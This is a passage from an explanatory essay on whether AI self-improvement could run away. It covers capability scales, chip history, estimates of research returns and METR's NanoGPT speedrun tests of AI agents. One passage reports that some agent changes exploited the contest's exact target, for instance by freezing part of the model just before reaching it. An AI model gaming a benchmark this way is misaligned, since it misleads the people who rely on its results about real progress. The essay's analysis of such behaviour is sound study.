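Even without a new method, the existing ceilings may be far above today's level. A ceiling a million times higher leaves room for about 20 doublings. These would take ten years at one doubling every six months, roughly Forethought's 2025 estimate for AI software, and less than two years at one doubling a month.

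## Why the same progress can look linear or exponential

The curves in the earlier sections describe a quantity called A, and their shapes depend on what A measures. Two people can agree about every task an AI system has learned to do and still disagree about whether its progress was linear or exponential, because they use different scales.

### Chess ratings and the odds of winning

Felten's argument for diminishing returns began with chess programs, whose Elo ratings rose along a nearly straight line. Elo ratings predict the results of games. If one player's rating is d points above another's, and we ignore draws, then:

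chance of winning = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

The odds of winning, meaning the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss, are 10^(d/400), so every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by 10.

Suppose a program starts with the same rating as an opponent that never improves, and gains 50 points a year. After 8 years it leads by 400 points and wins ten games for every one it loses. After 16 years it leads by 800 points and wins a hundred for every loss, and after 24 years it wins a thousand. The rating has grown linearly, while the odds of winning have grown exponentially, by 33% a year. The chance of winning has gone from 50% to 91%, 99% and 99.9%, so by that measure progress has almost stopped.

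*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point about Elo, which is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. On that measure, the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Ord thinks it is unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" better describes progress in computer chess.

The same thing happens with any exponential growth. If

A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

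then

log A(t) = log A₀ + kt

which is a straight line with slope k. In general, the speed of log A equals the percentage growth rate of A, so log A accelerates only if A's percentage growth rate is rising.

Milder changes of scale also alter the growth exponent. If A follows the power-law rule with p = 1.5, then A² follows it with p = 1.25, and if A has p = 0.5, A² has p = 0.75. Squaring keeps p on the same side of 1, but taking logarithms can turn an elasticity above 1 into exactly 1. For example, the double exponential from Ord's rule A log A has an elasticity above 1 at every level, but its logarithm grows as an ordinary exponential, which has an elasticity of exactly 1.

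### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its exponential

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works much like Elo, with benchmarks as the opponents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D as:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If we treat the score as a chance of success, each ECI point multiplies the odds by e^α. On the WeirdML benchmark, α is 0.08, so each point raises the odds by about 8%. On ARC-AGI, α is 0.21, so each point raises them by about 23%.

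The table shows equal steps in ECI on four other scales. For the time horizon, it uses a rule of thumb from Epoch AI's *FAQ* that 5 ECI points roughly matched one doubling when the index came out. The last three columns give multiples of the first row.

| ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Odds of success on WeirdML | Time horizon | e^ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 140 | 39% | 2.2 | 4 | about 22,000 |
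| 150 | 59% | 5 | 16 | about 485 million |
| 160 | 76% | 11 | 64 | about 11 trillion |

If each step takes a year, the ECI grows linearly, the WeirdML score follows an S-curve, and the other three grow exponentially at very different rates.

The last column follows Cunningham and colleagues, who define capability as e^ECI in their calculations, so that equal gains in points become equal percentage gains. Percentages of the ECI itself would mean little because its zero is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 for convenience. On the exponential scale, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI about 6.5% more capable, and doubling efficiency makes it about 90 times as capable.

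These large numbers don't make the feedback loop stronger. Suppose one ECI point raises research effort by 10%. The elasticity of research effort to capability is then 0.1, and multiplying it by the other elasticity, 6.5, gives 0.65 for the two steps together. If we defined capability as e^(ECI/10) instead, the elasticities would be 1 and 0.65, and their product would still be 0.65. Cunningham and colleagues' test for acceleration in algorithmic efficiency uses only this product, so its result doesn't depend on how we define capability.

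Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) objects that the equal spacing comes from the assumed S-shape of the formula. A straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about equally well. Using it instead would barely change the broad trend. A more serious problem, according to the essay, is that the benchmarks change along with the models.

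Both the ECI and METR's time horizon appear to speed up in 2024. Reasoning models arrived that year, and so did many new tests of reasoning. These newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's measure similarly combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and its trend bends near the switch from one set to the other. Both measures may therefore be distorted in the same way, in which case their agreement doesn't confirm that progress sped up. The essay calls its evidence "far from conclusive" because a real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

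Whoever designs a benchmark can stretch or compress parts of its scale by choosing and weighting the tasks, as Lizka (2026) points out in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. Measures with natural units, such as algorithmic efficiency, don't have this problem, though an AI system that is ten times as efficient isn't necessarily ten times as capable.

### Blow-ups that survive a change of scale

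Taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't remove a blow-up. If A blows up at a certain date, log A blows up at the same date, because log A rises without limit whenever A does. The table shows this for p = 2 and k = 1, with natural logarithms.

| Time left before the blow-up | A | log A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0 |
| 5 weeks | 10 | 2.3 |
| 4 days | 100 | 4.6 |
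| 9 hours | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 32 seconds | 1 million | 13.8 |

Both columns become infinite at the same moment. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does, and shows that either both blow up or neither does. His theorem about improvement in rounds also gives the same result for similar measures, since changing the capability scale doesn't change how long a round lasts. These results have limited practical use, because half a minute before the blow-up, log A has only doubled since the nine-hour mark, and the model would probably have stopped matching reality long before then.

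Dissimilar measures of the same progress can produce differently shaped growth curves. Suppose an AI system does one task after another, and its success rate rises steadily from 90% to 100% over ten months. The average number of tasks between failures is 1 divided by the failure rate. It starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and is infinite after ten. This is exactly the hyperbolic growth of the p = 2 rule, although the failure rate only fell steadily from 10% to zero.

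Ord compares this to black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations contain an infinity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. The equations also contain an infinity at the centre, which did not go away when physicists changed coordinates.

Computer chess may already be an example. The best programs never lose to a human player, so their odds of winning are infinite if we ignore draws, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. Players lose high-level games only by making a clear mistake, and these programs no longer make any that a person could exploit.

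### What an infinite time horizon would mean

METR's time horizon resembles the average time between failures. METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. If h is the model's horizon and t is the time a task takes a skilled person, the curve gives:

odds of success = (h/t)^α

Here α is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, which is the 50% in METR's definition. If h rises without limit and α stays the same, the odds of success on a task of any given length also rise without limit. An infinite horizon on this curve would therefore mean that the model completes every task of the kind METR tests, however long. (By the bare definition, a model that succeeded 60% of the time at every length would also have an infinite horizon, and it would still fail four tasks in ten.)

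An infinite time horizon would not show that a model was as intelligent as a person. METR mostly tests routine professional work on a computer, and Ord notes that a model could do all of it while lacking creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience. Another model might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. An infinite horizon would also not shorten the rounds of self-improvement, because the horizon measures how long a task the AI can handle, not how fast it works.

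Finite horizons are also hard to interpret. *General capability* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

The essay suggests that the exponential comes partly from measuring tasks by how long they take people. That time seems to rise exponentially with difficulty, so a model that improves by equal steps in difficulty gains exponentially in hours. In METR's data, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of the tasks completed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, likewise found that the horizon rises roughly exponentially with its capability score. Hours may still be the better unit for some purposes, since employers pay for labour by the hour,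 though a model that can do an eight-hour task can't necessarily do a day's work.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single capability score also doesn't show which abilities are improving. The self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow" capabilities. AI's effect on the economy depends on a much wider range, which they call "broad" capabilities. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency doesn't include broad capabilities.

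Broad capabilities also accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows with p = 1.2, so each doubling raises its percentage growth rate by 15%. Suppose each doubling also reduces the broad-capability gain from a further 1% of efficiency by 19%, perhaps because the data for other kinds of work are missing. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by about 7% with each doubling of efficiency. If k is 1 and a 1% efficiency gain initially raises broad capabilities by 1%, efficiency becomes infinite after five years, but broad capabilities never exceed 28 times their starting level.

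Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities, mainly in easily checked work such as software and mathematics, are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad capabilities. AI might then solve famous mathematical problems while making slow progress at messier work.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the gap could last because AI systems get good at what they can practise, and AI companies lack the data for practising most things. Code is an exception because the text is the work. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anybody doing the work, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Algorithms that learn more from each example wouldn't help where there are no examples.

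Reed doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could simulate what is missing. They would have no reliable way to tell whether a new model was better at a job they couldn't observe. Even in coding, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-Bench. Some information also doesn't exist until people reveal what they want by buying, voting or complaining. An isolated AI that improved itself against tests would get better at the tests but not necessarily at the work, because a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Reed therefore expects broad capabilities to come from putting AI to work throughout the economy. He admits his claim about the companies' data is partly a guess.

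The strongest argument for spillover is that AI research could produce a better way of learning. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, discovers algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. Like people, such a system wouldn't need to master every job in advance. Reed replies that researchers need a wide range of real problems to tell whether one learning method is better than another. That is a good objection to a completely isolated laboratory, but AI companies could get some of those problems from the work their many customers share. A lack of data might then delay broad progress without stopping it.

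So far, different abilities have tended to improve together. Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number per model predicted scores fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. However, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. The pattern is weak evidence for spillover, because companies have been training their models on many kinds of task at once. It doesn't show what would happen to the other abilities if a company put nearly all its effort into AI research.

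## What the history of computer chips shows

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so chips offer a long record of a technology that helps improve itself. Their clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second, grew by about 30% a year until 2004 and has barely grown since. Transistor density, the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a given area of silicon, kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling took more research than the last.

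### The end of faster clocks

*CPU DB*, a database of processors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, begins with Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first single-chip microprocessor. It ran at up to 0.74 megahertz (MHz), or 740,000 steps a second. In the table below, the speeds for 1979 and 2004 come from Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, and the last speed comes from Intel (2024).

| Year | Intel chip | Clock frequency | Average yearly growth since the row above |
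|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 4004 | 0.74 MHz | – |
| 1979 | 8088 | 5 MHz | 27% |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3,800 MHz | 30% |
| 2024 | Core i9-14900KS | 6,200 MHz | 2.5% |

If clock speeds had kept growing as they did from 1979 to 2004, the 2024 chip would have run at over 600,000 MHz. Intel called that chip the world's fastest desktop processor, and later chips have slightly lower clock speeds. The current flagships of Intel and its rival AMD both peak at 5,700 MHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel leaker claims Nova Lake desktop chips have 5.1 GHz clock limit*. A leaked document described in Tom's Hardware's *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* lists 5,500 MHz for the fastest chip in Intel's next generation.

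The earlier growth relied on a rule called Dennard scaling, which Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out for shrinking transistors. It follows from the formula for the power a transistor uses when it switches:

power = CV²F

C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to switch the transistor at a given voltage. V is the supply voltage and F is the clock frequency. If engineers halve every length in a transistor, its capacitance halves, it can switch twice as fast, and four transistors fit in the space of one. The heat then depends on the voltage.

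| Change when every length halves | Voltage also halves | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 1/2 | × 1/2 |
| Voltage squared | × 1/4 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per transistor | × 1/4 | × 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 4 | × 4 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 4 |

If transistors shrink to half their length and width and the voltage also halves, a chip of the same size holds four times as many transistors, all twice as fast, and gets no hotter. If the voltage stays constant, the chip gives off four times as much heat. To bring the heat back to its old level, designers would have to run the clock at half the speed it had before the transistors shrank.

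Voltage couldn't keep falling because transistors never turn off completely. Below the threshold voltage needed to turn a transistor on, a small current still leaks through. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that this leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can make the leakage up to ten times as large. The effect depends on temperature, not transistor size, so shrinking transistors doesn't help. Dennard had already noted in 1974 that some voltages could not shrink. From the 130-nanometre generation of chips onwards, supply voltage fell slowly, if at all.

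Chips were already running hot by then because designers had raised the clock frequency faster than Dennard's rule allowed. In the 1990s, according to Horowitz (2014), voltage fell only with the square root of transistor size, while frequency rose with the inverse square. At those rates, each halving of size quadruples the heat per unit of area. From Intel's 386 of 1985 to the Pentium 4, frequency rose 200-fold, and Danowitz and colleagues calculate that heat per unit of area should have risen by the same factor. It rose only about 32-fold because designers saved power in ways such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip, but the gains from such methods had also levelled off.

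Much of the extra clock frequency came from splitting each instruction into more, shorter steps, called pipeline stages. The 386 had two stages and a late Pentium 4 had more than thirty. With faster transistors alone, processors around 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz. The smooth exponential therefore combined several kinds of progress, and nobody could have told from the curve alone that some of them were about to run out.

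In May 2004 Intel cancelled its next Pentium 4, code-named Tejas, as Burt (2004) reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*. The reason seems to have been trouble with power consumption and producing high-frequency chips, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. That October, Intel also dropped a 4,000 MHz version of the existing chip. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) predicted that Intel would probably pass 4,000 MHz in 2006 anyway, but Intel didn't. Even in hindsight, people disagree about when the curve bent. Danowitz and colleagues date the stall to 2000, while The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates it to 2007.

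Intel and its competitors turned to chips with several processors, or cores. Two cores at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed, and slower cores can use a lower voltage. If the voltage is 20% lower, the pair uses 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64 times as much power as the single core. Graphics processors, which AI companies now use to train their models, have thousands of simple units working in parallel. Extra cores speed up only the work that programmers can divide among them, a limit described by Amdahl's law.

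Processors have continued to improve in other ways. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fits a straight line to 9,161 results on a standard speed test from 2017 to 2024, and the line rises by about 1.1 points a year. The results are too scattered, and the period too short, to show that this growth is linear. But anyone who measured progress only by clock frequency would have missed it.

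### What it took to keep density doubling

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to Danowitz and colleagues, the number grew 16,000-fold in the 25 years after Intel's 386 processor. Part of this growth came from bigger chips, whose area rose from 103 to as much as 296 square millimetres. The number of transistors per square millimetre therefore rose about 5,600-fold, which is also a doubling about every two years.

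Transistor density had a separate physical limit. A transistor contains a thin insulating layer, and The Shape of Code notes that too much current leaks through when this layer is less than seven atoms thick. Halving a seven-atom layer twice would leave fewer than two atoms. *MOS Scaling*, by Thompson, Packan and Bohr of Intel, had warned of this limit and called for new insulating materials. In 2007 a redesigned layer made of materials such as hafnium oxide allowed transistors to keep shrinking, but it didn't restart the growth of clock frequency.

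Transistors are still shrinking. Intel's next desktop chips reportedly use a "2-nanometre-class" process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, although the name refers to the process generation, not the size of a transistor.

Chip density grew at a constant percentage rate because research effort grew by about 7% a year, not because the process sustained itself. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

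The industry also needed more capital. A factory for the most advanced chips costs more than ten billion dollars and takes years to build. *Summary*, Harris's (2024) digest of Thorstad's paper, calls the increase in capital and labour from 1971 to 2014 "astronomical".

These figures give a rough estimate of r, the returns to research. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore produced about five doublings of density, so r was about 5. If we ignore crowding among researchers, β is 1/5, or 0.2, and each doubling of density takes about 15% more research than the one before.

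With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent p would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which gives growth slower than exponential. In this model, if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have reached about 1,300 times its 1971 level by 2014, and each doubling would by then have taken nearly eight years. Density actually rose about three million-fold over that period.

Bostrom's argument for an intelligence explosion and Solomonoff's model both rely on assumptions that the history of computer chips contradicts. Harris reports that Bostrom claimed a roughly constant design effort had produced the past doublings in computer hardware. Solomonoff's model similarly assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of research.

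### A feedback loop with a steady growth rate

Faster chips have long helped engineers design faster ones. By 2005, according to Horowitz and colleagues, the best design software could choose the voltages and transistor sizes for a given circuit. *MOS Scaling* had a co-author who worked in an Intel group called Technology Computer Aided Design. If recursive self-improvement includes processes in which people still take part, the chip industry has practised it for decades.

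Yet density grew at a steady percentage rate, and clock frequency almost completely stopped growing. One reason is that engineers still had to decide what to build, however fast the design software became. The largest energy savings came from changing the task so that it needed less computation, and Horowitz and colleagues wrote that no tools existed for this because it took expert knowledge of each application.

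After adjusting for better manufacturing, Danowitz and colleagues found that improvements in processor design and software had made processors about a hundred times faster since the 386, about the same gain as from faster transistors. An AI system that was very good at processor design could therefore speed up an important part of chip progress even if it had no effect on manufacturing.

The evidence for such a system is limited. Google has used AI to arrange blocks of circuitry on its AI chips since 2020, but outside researchers have disputed whether it does this better than conventional software. Arranging blocks is also a much smaller task than designing a processor, and a better arrangement doesn't shrink the transistors.

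The estimate of r may also be too high because it leaves out the help researchers got from computers. Research effort rose 18-fold even though researchers had better computers every year, so ideas may have become harder to find at a faster rate than β = 0.2 suggests. If each doubling of density made researchers 15% more productive through better tools, correcting for that would raise β to about 0.4 and lower r to about 2.5. For r to be as low as 1, each doubling would have had to make them 74% more productive, which seems like a lot for software that left most of the important decisions to people.

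### If the chips did the research

Chip density would grow very differently if AI systems took over all the research on it, starting at the pace of today's human researchers and always running on the newest chips. If doubling the density allows twice as many AI researchers to work, p rises from 0.8 to 1.8. The table compares this with human research, assuming that r = 5 and the first doubling takes two years in every case.

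| | Fixed number of human researchers | 7% more human researchers each year | Chips do the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling takes | 2.3 years | 2 years | 14 months |
| Third doubling takes | 2.6 years | 2 years | 8 months |
| Fifth doubling takes | 3.5 years | 2 years | 11 weeks |
| First ten doublings take | 40 years | 20 years | 4.7 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three columns. In the last column, each doubling takes 15% more research than the one before but also doubles the number of researchers, so it takes only 57% as long. The curve blows up after about 4.7 years. It would blow up after 4 years if ideas didn't get harder to find, so diminishing returns as strong as those in chip research delay it by only about eight months.

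Thorstad cites the falling productivity of chip research as one reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. In the discussion below Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, replied that growth can be hyperbolic even with strong diminishing returns, and Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle. On their own, the chip figures are slight evidence for runaway growth, because an r of 5 is far above the threshold.

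Sunehag (2026) notes in *From Grind to Grasp* that it also matters whether one counts human effort or machine computation. As machines take over research, total computation per improvement can rise while human effort falls. His own definition of recursive self-improvement is stricter and requires each new system to be able to make comparable further improvements with less work.

The calculation above overstates how quickly chips would improve because it assumes that research needs only researchers. Suppose instead that chip research depends equally on researchers and on equipment, such as test factories and measuring instruments, and that the amount of equipment is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then speed up research by only 41%, and p would fall to 1.3. The blow-up would take about 11 years instead of 4.7. For p to fall to 1, the researchers' share of the contribution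 would have to be only a fifth.

The end of Dennard scaling causes a similar problem. When voltage stops falling, a chip with twice as many transistors can't run them all at full speed without using more power. If each doubling of density raises usable computing by only 41%, p is again 1.3. If equipment and power both limit the loop in this way, a doubling of density raises the speed of research by only 19% and p is about 1.05. The blow-up is then nearly 60 years away, and somewhat steeper diminishing returns would prevent it.

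Factories add a delay that more researchers can't easily remove. In the table's last column, the fifth doubling takes 11 weeks, but a new kind of chip can't do research until somebody has built the machines to make it and produced it in large numbers. If these steps always take at least some minimum time, however short, Ord's theorem rules out a blow-up. Growth could still speed up for a while, because a larger AI workforce might find bigger improvements for each generation of chips.

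Physical limits would end even a slow version of this growth. Doubling the density of a flat chip shrinks the space between transistors by about 30%, and transistors can't be smaller than the atoms they're made of. Stacking transistors in layers would leave more room but make the heat harder to remove.

### How far the comparison with AI software goes

In both chip research and AI software research, people have done most of the work, and the number of researchers has grown while ideas have become harder to find. The past growth rate in either field is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the technology did its own research.

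The value of r for chips doesn't carry over to AI software. Chip makers got five doublings of density from each doubling of research partly because the same step, making everything smaller, kept working for decades. Software may have no equivalent step. An r of 5 would put the AI software loop far above the threshold, but the chip record is just as compatible with an r of 0.8 for software.

AI software also has much shorter delays than chipmaking. A better algorithm can run on all the chips a company already owns, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterward. Some software improvements have to wait for a new training run, but that takes months, while a new chip factory takes years. If both loops passed the threshold, the software loop could speed up much further than the chip loop before delays began to limit it.

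Limits are easier to foresee in chips than in software. Dennard identified the voltage problem thirty years before it stopped the growth of clock frequency, and engineers could count the atoms left in the insulating layer. Nobody can make a comparable calculation of how much more efficient AI algorithms could become, but that isn't evidence that the limit is far away.

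## How fast AI software improvements get harder to find

Researchers can estimate how quickly the work needed for each improvement in AI software is rising, even without knowing the software's limits. For a loop that runs on fixed hardware, growth runs away if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1, and most are based on very little data.

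### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If a field's efficiency grows by 30% a year while its number of researchers grows by 20%, r is 1.5. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive this method from Jones's research equation, which in terms of growth rates is:

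growth rate of A = θI^λ / A^β

I is the research input and θ (theta) is a constant. Suppose that A and I both grow by constant percentages, which economists call a steady path. The left-hand side is then constant, so I^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate. I^λ grows λ times as fast as I, and A^β grows β times as fast as A. With g for a growth rate, this gives:

λ × g_I = β × g_A, so r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

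Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth can give a badly wrong estimate of r when a field is off the steady path. In a field where λ and β are both 1, the true r is 1. If the number of researchers stops growing, efficiency still rises by the same amount every year. In the year it goes from 10 to 11, the division gives 10% over 0%, which is infinite. If efficiency and staff were instead both growing by 10% a year and the field suddenly doubled its staff, efficiency growth would rise to only 20%, and the division would give about 0.2.

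Estimates for Stockfish, a leading chess program, show how large the error can be. Erdil and his co-authors counted every 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency and measured research input by the number of tests the developers ran per day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole equation to 255 data points gave 0.83. If chess programs did this research themselves, an r of 2.4 would mean runaway growth, while 0.83 would mean a slowdown.

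On a steady path, an r of 0.83 would turn 23% growth in testing into only 19% growth in efficiency. The rest of the 55% would have to come from something else, such as easy gains early in the project or the jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions. The fitted estimate of 0.83 also has a standard error of 0.15, which puts it only slightly more than one standard error below 1.

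### Estimates for five kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software. The range for chess below follows from its standard error.

| Software | r by simple division | Fitted r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
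| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Only SAT solvers have a range entirely above 1, and their data may be the weakest. Their efficiency figure combines the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a paper's remark that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. The estimates for the last four fields each use a single growth rate for the whole period, plus assumptions about which values are plausible. The central estimates of λ in these fields run from 1.3 to 2.1, although crowding among researchers should keep λ at or below 1.

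Another problem is that research input in these four fields is measured by the number of people who published papers on the subject. A count of only the people working on the best systems often grows faster because it starts from a lower base. If the true research input in computer vision grew twice as fast as the number of authors, r would be about 0.7 instead of 1.4. The estimates also leave out the growth in computing power for experiments.

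A long record doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Erdil and colleagues had 66 years of data on the productivity of the whole US economy, but productivity and research input had risen so closely together that the data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They couldn't even rule out that research input had no effect. Separating λ from β matters because r alone doesn't determine how fast growth speeds up. An r of 1.4 could mean λ = 1 and β = 0.71, which gives p = 1.29, or λ = 0.2 and β = 0.14, which gives p = 1.06.

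In their Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson relied mainly on the computer vision estimate. For large language models, which are more relevant to the self-improvement loop, they could cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI that put r at least as high as in vision. They also note that the vision estimate concerns the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run the trained system.

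Cunningham and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that software research does not reach self-sustaining acceleration without further feedback loops. The papers are consistent with this, because an r above 1 produces acceleration only once better software also adds researchers.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Contestants use the same eight graphics processors and must reach the same score at predicting unseen text, but they can change almost anything else about the training.

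Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. In a July study of the contest, METR (2026) estimated that this took about 1,650 hours of human work, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. The average record made training 4.4% faster, but early records were far more productive than later ones. The table combines METR's estimates with simple arithmetic.

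| | Records before about number 19 | Records 19 to 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May 2024 to January 2025 | January 2025 to April 2026 |
| Total speed-up | about 14-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Average gain per record | about 16% | about 1.3% |
| Human work | about $50,000 | about $200,000 |
| Work per 1% gain | about $200 | about $2,500, or 16 hours |

Much of the twelvefold rise in the work needed per gain came from running out of ideas to borrow. In an April note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by the source of their ideas. Only one of the first 20 was an invention, the training method Muon, which makers of much larger models have since adopted. Most of the others applied or adapted existing work, such as a newly released software library that made training 30% faster. A third of the remaining 57 were inventions. In a July study, METR estimates that an invention takes about eight times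 as much work per 1% gain as a borrowed idea.

Since January 2025, the work needed for a 1% gain has stayed stable. METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%. It also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates for the six records were about a third too low, so METR scaled all its estimates up. The scaled estimates showed no trend over time in the hours needed per 1% gain. Both contributors said that the remaining ideas had become harder to find while their tools and intuition had improved, so these improvements may have offset a rise in difficulty.

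METR infers that β was close to 0 over this period, because the cost of a 1% gain did not rise while training became about twice as fast. But the same figures can also give an r of only about 0.5, since total work rose from $50,000 to $250,000, or 2.3 doublings, while speed doubled only 1.2 times. If the contestants put in another $750,000 of work, an r of 0.5 implies a further twofold speed-up, while a constant cost of $2,500 per 1% gain implies a further 20-fold one. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a much wider range.

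The low value of r also depends on leaving out the research that the early record-setters borrowed. Suppose that research had cost $1 million. Total work would then have grown from $1.05 million to $1.25 million, only a quarter of a doubling, and r would be about 5. The contest is one of the best-documented examples of AI software research, but its data are consistent with values of r both above and below 1.

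### What six AI models added

By March 2026, four of the speedrun records credited an AI system alongside a person. *Aster* (2026), which describes one of these systems, gives the speed-ups from three of them as 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. These are typical of human records from the same period. The fourth system, Station, found that the training program had been ignoring one of its settings, an error people had missed for months. METR classed none of the four contributions as deep, but it doesn't know how much help the systems had from people or how many of their attempts failed.

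METR's July study tested AI agents more directly. Six models started from record 78, which trained in about 86 seconds, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR then retested their solutions, because small random differences in training time can look like progress. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had gained nothing. GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

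METR summarises these results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 having the highest. The $3,300 figure depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. It would be $120 if people needed $1,000 per 1% improvement, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

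The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of its solution, largely by varying the same few settings. Its best idea was a faster way to load the training data, which it found by timing each step of the program. The maintainer rejected some other changes because they exploited the contest's exact target, for example by freezing part of the model just before the model reached it.

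The test was somewhat unfair to the agents. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of their costs, partly because METR gave them constant access to 32 graphics processors. The cost figure for humans leaves out computing. METR thinks a more efficient setup would make the same gains cheaper but probably not larger. The agents also worked alone, although people working with AI might do better than either people or agents alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

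### Low and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why agents start well and then stall. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples more cheaply than a person but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is:

h × e^(−ux − vy) + (1 − h) × e^(−ux)

The share of apples that agents can reach is h (Cunningham and Shetty write it as λ). Spending on people is x and spending on agents is y. People find apples at rate u, and agents find them at rate v. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

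Suppose agents can reach only the lowest 30% of the apples, but find those ten times as fast as people for the same money. In the table, there are 100 apples at the start, u is 0.02 per thousand dollars, and v is 0.2 per thousand dollars.

| Money spent | Apples left by people alone | Apples left by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 90 | 81 |
| $10,000 | 82 | 74 |
| $20,000 | 67 | 70.5 |
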